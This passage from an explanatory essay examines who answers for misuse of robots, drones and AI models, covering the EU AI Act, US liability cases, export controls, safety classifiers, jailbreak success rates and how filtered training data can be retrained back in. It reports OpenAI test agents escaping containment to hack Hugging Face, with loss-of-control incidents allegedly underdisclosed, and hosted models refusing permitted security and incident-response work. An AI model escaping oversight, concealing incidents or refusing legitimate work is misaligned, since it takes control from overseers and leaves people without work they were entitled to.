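The government may also stop buying. Lin called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Under the Constitution, however, officials may not end a contract merely to punish a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern, unless the government's interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

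The courts divided over penalties. The Pentagon's best argument is that keeping Claude out of its contractors' work is not really a penalty. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the department could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on Claude. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already let agencies deal with risky subcontractors. The department could also have required in its contracts that systems not rely on Claude. Either way, it would not have needed to call Anthropic a threat to national security.

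Hegseth's order to contractors is much harder to defend, since it applied even to business that had nothing to do with the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic estimated that the measures as a whole could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 and eliminate between half and all of its defence-related business. A smaller supplier might not survive such losses, so it would probably accept any term the Pentagon proposed. This would make it harder for makers to restrict harmful uses, at least if they sell to the federal government.

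On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case over the penalty. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The court had not announced a decision by early December, and the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

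## The view that suppliers should answer for foreseeable misuse

Anthropic wanted the right to restrict two uses of its models. Some lawmakers and lawyers would go further and require a company that sells a robot or an AI model to guard against harmful uses it could reasonably expect, even if its instructions forbid them. If the company does nothing and someone gets hurt, it could be fined or have to compensate the victim.

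The European Union applies this idea to some AI systems. American courts have long applied a version of it to ordinary products, though they rarely hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's crime.

### Why the stated purpose might not be enough

Suppliers write their own descriptions of what their products are for. If they were responsible only for those uses, a drone company could print "not for use against people" on the box and keep selling to buyers it knew would ignore the warning. The supplier also tends to know best what the product can do, and can sometimes prevent harm cheaply. A victim usually can't, and the person who caused the harm may have no money to pay for it.

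The main objection is that manufacturers would have to answer for other people's crimes. When someone straps a grenade to a camera drone, the decision to kill is theirs, not the manufacturer's. People can hurt each other with almost any useful object, and after an attack, observers can easily believe that the supplier should have foreseen it. A company that had to pay for every such attack might withdraw useful products or start spying on its customers.

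Supporters can reply that they are asking for reasonable care, not insurance against every crime. A supplier would be at fault only if it could have expected the misuse and had a sensible way to prevent it. Before July 2016, the maker of the Dallas robot could have said that no American police force was known to have killed anyone with a robot, but it can't say so now. However, a bomb-disposal robot has to be able to place an explosive charge, so even a maker that fully expects another such killing may have no sensible way to prevent it, short of refusing to sell to the police.

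### Intended purpose and misuse in EU law

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Because advertising counts, a company that promotes its software to detectives cannot easily rely on small print that excludes police work.

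"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. It does not have to be illegal. The Dallas killing was probably lawful, but a similar use of an AI system would still count as misuse if the provider had supplied the system for something else. (The Dallas robot itself would probably not count as an AI system, since a person steered it.)

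The definition matters most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for policing, border control or hiring. Article 9 requires their providers to look for and reduce risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Most suppliers have no such duty. While preparing the law, the European Commission expected about 85 per cent of AI systems to face no requirements.

"Human behaviour" does not obviously include deliberate crime. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from European machinery law, where a typical concern is a hurried worker reaching around a safety guard, so a provider could argue that it does not cover a determined attacker. The 2026 amendments weaken that argument because they use the same phrase in a ban aimed at deliberate abuse.

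The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers an ordinary image generator if three things are true:

- such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result
- users can get them without significant technical modification
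- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse when choosing safeguards. Such misuse includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, according to the regulation's explanatory text.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). It also divides responsibility between users and providers, which is one answer to the objection about other people's crimes. Users break the law if they set out to make the images, and providers break it if they supply a system without adequate safeguards. A provider that took proper precautions is not at fault merely because someone defeated them, but it must correct misuse that it observes or others report. The Act has no comparable ban on systems that people turn into weapons.

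### Who is responsible when a customer changes the purpose

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that particular system. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

The original supplier must still help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

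Article 25 therefore puts most of the responsibility on whoever repurposes the tool rather than on its supplier. This is reasonable up to a point, since the customer knows about the new use and the supplier may never hear of it. The exemption is harder to defend because it lets a supplier that forbids high-risk uses refuse to explain its system's weaknesses to a customer who ignores the ban, and the people that customer assesses would bear the consequences.

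Customers may also take on these duties by accident. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" for this reason. In the article's example, Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company might then have a provider's duties for software it did not build.

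### A police force that assesses suspects

Suppose a police force in an EU country licenses an AI assistant that its supplier sells for office work. Detectives connect it to their case files and have it rate how likely each suspect is to offend again.

The police force first has to check whether this use is legal. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists individual crime prediction among nine banned practices, when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. If the assistant rated people only on their age, address and temperament, the force could not use it, whatever the supplier's terms allowed. The ban does not cover software that helps officers assess someone's involvement in a crime from verifiable facts.

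If the ratings also draw on evidence such as past offences, the tool is probably legal but high-risk. The Act lists five high-risk police uses, including judging how reliable evidence is and assessing someone's risk of reoffending. The force becomes the tool's provider by giving an office assistant this purpose. It has to manage the tool's risks, keep logs, check the quality of the data, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database. It also has to plan for misuse by its own officers, such as a detective treating a high score as proof of guilt or looking up a neighbour.

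The assistant's supplier must cooperate unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A usage policy like OpenAI's, which forbids law enforcement use without approval, might release the supplier from this duty, but a court could want a more explicit statement. If the supplier had advertised the assistant to detectives, assessing suspects might be part of the assistant's intended purpose. The supplier would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

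The legal route differs slightly if the force downloads a bare model and builds its own tool. Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The force would be the provider because it built the system, not because it changed an existing system's purpose. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes four groups with different duties: companies that supply the underlying models, people who train them further, people who build them into products, and users. A police force that retrained a model and put it into its own software would belong to the last three groups.

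The force would not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. If it started using the tool before then and did not significantly change the tool's design, it would have until 2 August 2030. The ban on pure profiling and the ordinary data protection rules already apply.

### General-purpose models, armies and the new dates

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that do not depend on what a particular customer does. They must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. An EU code of practice for these developers lists help with chemical and biological weapons as one such risk.

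These duties come closest to requiring a developer to plan for misuse by criminals it has no dealings with. They would probably not cover a specialised drug-discovery program like MegaSyn, because it is not a general-purpose model and the Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research.

The Act's rules on misuse also leave out military use, although armies have turned far more civilian technology into weapons than anyone else. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems insofar as people supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". An army could therefore adapt a civilian system to choose targets without becoming a provider under the Act. A system that also helps police investigate burglaries would not qualify for the exclusion,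 because it is not used exclusively for those purposes.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards. The dates are now:

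| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, including crime prediction based solely on profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as policing and hiring, including the rule on changed purposes | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
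| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Most robots will come under the EU's machinery regulation instead. The amendments removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the regulation by August 2028.

### A fertiliser bomb and American product liability

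In the United States, state law mostly determines when a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its products cause. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Manufacturers often have to allow for careless users, such as drivers who speed, but courts often treat deliberate crime as a "superseding cause", an event that breaks the legal link between the manufacturer's conduct and the injury.

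A leading case is *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). In February 1993 terrorists killed six people at the World Trade Center with a van bomb made from fertiliser ingredients. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued several fertiliser manufacturers. It argued that the companies knew people could make bombs from their products and could have used additives to make the products less explosive.

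A federal court dismissed the suit before trial, and the Third Circuit agreed. It held that the manufacturers had no duty to protect the Port Authority from this attack, because their products were not dangerous in themselves and the terrorists had made them into a bomb. The judges did not accept that earlier fertiliser bombings had made this one legally foreseeable, and treated the terrorists' crime as a superseding cause.

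The maker of a consumer drone could defend itself in much the same way if someone attached a grenade to one. Its claim that the attack was unforeseeable would be weaker, since the war in Ukraine has shown how well such drones work as weapons. But it could still argue that the attacker had altered the product, and the victim would need to identify a safer design.

A crime committed with a product does not always shield its manufacturer from liability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, victims and their families sued Boeing, alleging that its cockpit doors were too easy to force open. In 2003 a federal judge in New York, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss their claims. He held that Boeing should have foreseen that intruders might take over a cockpit and crash the plane.

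The difference between the two rulings makes some sense, because people expect a cockpit door to keep intruders out but don't expect fertiliser to resist a bomb-maker. An AI company that advertises its model's refusal to help with weapons may be closer to Boeing than to the fertiliser manufacturers, because it has offered the public a safeguard and someone could sue if the safeguard was poor.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product for this purpose. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind a chatbot app. The state of Florida's suit against OpenAI may provide another test. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The Florida Attorney General's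 *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI, CEO* alleges that ChatGPT "facilitates and encourages harm", including violence. If ChatGPT did encourage violence, OpenAI would find it harder to blame the user alone.

### The federal protection for gun makers

Congress has given gun makers more protection from lawsuits than fertiliser or drone makers have. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 generally bars lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers over harm from someone else's criminal use of a gun.

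One of the statute's exceptions covers companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns. Another covers design defects that cause injury when someone uses a gun as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". But if the gun went off because of a deliberate criminal act, the statute treats that act as the sole cause of the injury. Congress thus accepted the idea of foreseeable misuse but excluded deliberate crime from it.

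In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other gun companies. Mexico argued that the companies had knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers for Mexican cartels. The justices held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales, which required more than knowing that some dealers would break the law.

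If someone bolted a rifle to a robot dog and shot a passer-by, the federal statute would protect the rifle's manufacturer against most claims. It probably would not protect the robot's manufacturer, even though the robot was made for peaceful work. The robot's manufacturer would have to rely on the kind of defence that worked for the fertiliser companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

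California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

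The alleged incidents could be the state's best evidence of foreseeability if enough of them happened before July. A company that had repeatedly lost control of its agents would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen another escape.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him saying that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. His first point could help either side. If all the labs knew about the problem, OpenAI could have expected it too, but it may have been no more careless than its competitors.

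The suit is an imperfect test of whether suppliers should answer for misuse, because OpenAI was testing its own agents and no customer misused them. A court could find the attack foreseeable without deciding what responsibility a supplier has when someone else uses its product to cause harm. The EU's rules on foreseeable misuse might not have applied, since the AI Act generally excludes testing before a system's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

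California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not product liability law. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California courts have interpreted it broadly before. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. A similar ruling against OpenAI could let states act against risky AI products without showing that each one had a design defect.

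The fines California is seeking may not matter much. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger sum. California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands look more serious.

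### Export controls on the buyer and the use

Governments also hold exporters responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. Many export controls apply to listed products, such as missiles, which companies need a licence to send abroad. End-use controls depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer is likely to do with the product, so they can apply to unlisted products too.

Under American rules, a company needs a licence to export even an everyday item if it knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. A company also counts as knowing if it is aware that such use is highly probable. It may not ignore warning signs, such as a buyer who won't say what the goods are for or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. Exporters also need a licence to supply buyers the government has named on its Entity List.

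China applied this approach to consumer drones in 2023, when both armies in Ukraine were using Chinese models. Since 1 September of that year, exporters may not send even civilian drones that are not on the export control list abroad if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use them for military purposes. A company can still supply wedding photographers, but it should be suspicious if an unknown firm near a war zone orders 5,000 quadcopters.

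This partly answers the objection about other people's crimes, because the exporter is responsible for what it should have known about a particular customer. The approach works less well when the goods pass through several buyers. Both armies in Ukraine kept using Chinese drones and parts, and an exporter that sold to an ordinary electronics shop may have had no reason to suspect where they would end up.

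Open-weight AI models are even harder to control in this way, since the developer does not choose who downloads them. American export rules have traditionally not covered technology that its owner makes public, so they would have done little to stop the Chinese researchers who built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama.

End-use controls also do not apply to domestic sales, such as those to the Dallas police. Where they do apply, the government may approve of the use it is supposed to check. Vectus Global, the contractor that helps run Haiti's explosive drone campaign, has a US State Department licence to export defence services.

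## The view that technical design can prevent repurposing

Export controls, contracts and statutes work only on people who obey them or fear the penalty. Some engineers and AI researchers would rather build limits into the tool itself, so that someone who ignores the rules cannot easily do harm with it.

A limit built into a tool is attractive because it works in advance and applies to everyone. Boston Dynamics can disable a Spot robot under its sale terms, but only after someone has misused it and the company has found out. If the robot could not carry a working gun, then a thief, a second-hand buyer and a police force with a legal exemption would all be unable to arm it. But a built-in limit allows only the exceptions its designers thought of, and a user facing an emergency may not be able to override it.

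### Limits on robots and drones

A robot maker can design the robot's connectors to supply power and pass on commands only to accessories with a digital key that the maker has issued. The operator would then be unable to fire an unapproved gun through the robot's controls. However, the maker would have to approve every legitimate accessory, which would inconvenience researchers who build their own.

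A restricted connector stops only weapons that need the robot's power or controls. It would not stop a gun with its own battery and radio, or a grenade tied to a drone. It would also have made no difference in Dallas, where the robot held the explosive in its arm. A drone maker could program its aircraft not to take off with extra weight, but a small explosive may weigh no more than a camera or a package of medicine. The six companies that pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots promised only to explore technical features of this kind.

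There is much more experience with geofencing, which limits where a machine can go. The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced it in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compares its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warns the pilot near a zone and will not fly into it. The zones included airports, power plants and the White House, and the system also recognised temporary restrictions around emergencies such as wildfires, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*. Geofencing needs a satellite signal, an up-to-date map and software that the pilot cannot easily replace.

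On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that these would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. It had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

DJI's main reason was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. It pointed out that in more than a decade regulators had not made geofencing compulsory, preferring measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. DJI's maps also didn't always match those of the Federal Aviation Administration. And pilots who had received instant official approval for a flight still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone. DJI called such delays "simply unacceptable" for public safety agencies doing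 lifesaving work.

The delays are a good reason, at least for emergency services. DJI's claim that geofencing had "always been an educational" tool is less convincing, because it also stopped drones from entering some zones. But DJI did design the system for people who strayed into restricted airspace by accident, and it was never much of a defence against an attacker.

On 9 January, four days before the change took effect, an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision cast doubt on relying on pilots to follow the rules. The collision does show that some pilots ignore them, but the change cannot have caused it. If anything, the crash suggests that the old system did not reliably keep drones away from emergencies.

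Even a perfect geofence would do little about most of the armed drones in Haiti or Ukraine, because it restricts where a drone can fly, not what it is used for. A photographer might want to fly over the same street in Port-au-Prince as the Task Force. Soldiers who assemble their own drones can also leave out the geofencing software.

Remote disabling works only if the maker knows about the misuse and can connect to the robot. A maker could design a robot to stop working unless it connects to the company's servers every few weeks, so that a police force couldn't hide misuse indefinitely by keeping the robot offline. But the robot would also stop if its owner worked somewhere without a connection for too long, or if the maker went bankrupt. Anyone who broke into the maker's servers might also be able to disable every robot the company had sold.

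### Refusals and classifiers

The developer of a hosted model has more control because every request passes through its computers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also add classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests and answers that seem harmful.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from a written set of rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

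The new version needs only about 1 per cent more computing. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity runs on every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. During a month of real use, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability.

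*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many different requests. Specifically, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on two or three questions would not count, although those answers might be enough for somebody who already knew the rest.

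Researchers have defeated safeguards on many AI models and on robots that such models control. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Jailbreaking is getting harder, at least for biological misuse. The UK government says the time AISI's experts needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur but not much of one for a government laboratory.

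### Removing dangerous material from training data

Classifiers offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but users can train them away. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes knowledge related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The filter searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these words to need further checking. A classifier then examines the rest and discards those it rates as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier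 and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main training set.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The test questions covered biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models could not compare a list of possible answers, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as those trained on unfiltered text.

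O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers added safeguards after the main training.

Reversing the safeguard still does not take much, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could do it with less than $100 of computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which may be the harder part. The relatively harmless data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting truly dangerous material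 would require expertise, and people with that expertise have less need of the model.

Filtering also removes knowledge without removing the ability to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models could find it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore make up for much of what it never learned. (Someone who can search for the information could also read it without the model, so the extra danger may be small.)

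Newer methods are stronger in some respects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the most worrying models are far larger.

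The factor of 7,000 measures how much less the model learned in its original training, not how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times as robust against such attacks as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by training models to be bad at medicine. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. For a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring it back to the level of an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the original training, so the attack still takes little compute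 for anyone who has the text.

The results are less encouraging for specialised scientific models, which are more like the drug-discovery program MegaSyn. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, trained protein models on data that excluded all viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model. AISI called the method effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

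Filtering out MegaSyn's toxicity data could have made its legitimate work more dangerous, because the program needed that data to avoid harmful drugs. Developers of general models face a milder version of this problem wherever medicine and weapons research overlap. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, measured against random guessing, and preserved the model's useful abilities. The reduction was worthwhile, but most of the harmful capability remained.

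### When harmful and harmless uses look the same

Suppose a nurse and a poisoner type exactly the same question about a drug overdose. A classifier that receives only the question must either block both or allow both. No improvement in the classifier will change this, because the two people differ in what they plan to do with the answer.

The same problem arises with robots. The Dallas police told Micah Johnson that their robot was bringing him a phone, but it was carrying a bomb. It would have made the same trip down the hall with either one. An explosives sensor could detect the difference, but a bomb-disposal robot has to be able to carry explosives. A lock that prevented detonation near a person would be more useful, but it would need to detect people reliably, and it could stop a bomb squad from acting when someone was trapped close to a device.

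When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards meant to stop attackers also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting the attackers' commands. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, which Fortune (2026) identifies as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

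The requests were full of working attack code, so it was sensible for them to trigger the safeguards. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to have their own model ready before an attack. That advice is reasonable for a company with the necessary computers and staff, but a small hospital probably has neither.

The problem also comes up in less dramatic work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to look for security flaws in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on a user's own systems, but the software could not reliably verify that the project was his. He also finished the work with an open-weight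 model. As Cornelißen notes, this is one person's experience, but many other programmers responded to the developer's account.

### Vetted access

If the request can't reveal the user's purpose, the developer needs another source of information, such as the user's identity. Under vetted access, people who prove who they are and why they need a capability get a model with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI gives vetted users broader access to its models for computer security work. By April 2026 it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026). The highest tiers could use a version of GPT-5.4 that was less likely to refuse security work. Vetted users must still follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, and may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised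 tests. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's application page for business customers and security professionals, asks for identification and details of their professional use, but says that OpenAI does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

Vetting works better if the developer can also see what people do once they have access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit the most permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who use the models through another company's platform. This is a problem for security teams, which may have good reasons not to let an outside company store evidence from a break-in.

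For biology, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying that applicants meet them. The researchers who ran the MegaSyn exercise had suggested something similar. Developers can also build access control into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that knowledge of a sensitive subject, such as virology, stays in a separate part, which the developer can include for trusted users and leave out for everyone else. The method worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters and, like filtering, was more effective in larger models.

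All this depends on careful vetting, and Anthropic has had a serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, around 50,000 contractors who helped evaluate and train Anthropic's models could use them without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic concluded that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of suspicious conversations, so nobody was watching for misuse.

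### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even when harmful requests differ from harmless ones, they may be so rare that most of the requests a classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

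The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flags, or 8.7 per cent, are therefore correct. More than nine out of ten flagged users have done nothing wrong, although the classifier makes the right decision on 99.9 per cent of all requests.

If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the proportion of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this proportion depends heavily on *f*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

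| Assumption | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 of 100 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| False alarms on 0.05% of harmless requests | 95 of 100 | About 500 | 16% |
| Only 10 harmful requests in the million | 9 or 10 of 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones | About 90 of 100 | About 10 | 90% |

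The 0.05 per cent in the second row is the rate Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers. Even at that low rate, most flags would be wrong if only one request in 10,000 were harmful. A second check helps far more, which is a good argument for two-stage systems, but only if it uses something that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's identity. If the requests and everything else it receives are identical, it will repeat the first check's mistakes.

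After discovering the gap in its contractor vetting, Anthropic searched the 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. An AI model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from people it had asked to test its safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors and testers are not typical users, so the figures are weak evidence of how common misuse is elsewhere.

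### A lock that fails in an emergency

Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If a person reviews each one, reading 1,095 requests to find 95 harmful ones is manageable. If the system blocks every flagged request, it refuses between ten and eleven harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request prevents, on average, more than about ten times the harm that a wrongful refusal causes.

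Refusing requests for help with a nerve agent is plainly worth some false alarms. A student who can't get an answer about toxicology loses an afternoon, while a successful attack could kill hundreds of people. The case for refusal is less clear in computer security, where many of the requests that trigger false alarms come from defenders, and a refusal can be harmful when an attack is under way. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security researchers, argues that increasingly restrictive models slow down defenders while their adversaries work without such constraints. Refusals also prevent less harm if an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, as the Hugging Face team did.

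A lock on a robot or drone could lead to a death if it blocks a legitimate use. A fire service might need to fly a drone through a no-fly zone to find someone, or a bomb squad might need to attach a tool the robot's maker has never approved. DJI's experience suggests that makers will come under pressure to remove a lock that hinders such work, even if it also stops some dangerous flights.

The usual remedy is an override that lets a senior officer unlock the machine with a code and records who did it and when. This would deter casual misuse and leave evidence for an investigation. It would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because the police chief who approved the plan would presumably have approved the override too. Stopping him would have required someone outside the department, such as a judge or the manufacturer, to hold the code. A bomb squad would then have to reach that person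 before using the robot in an emergency.

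## Whether killing by remote control changes when deadly force is justified

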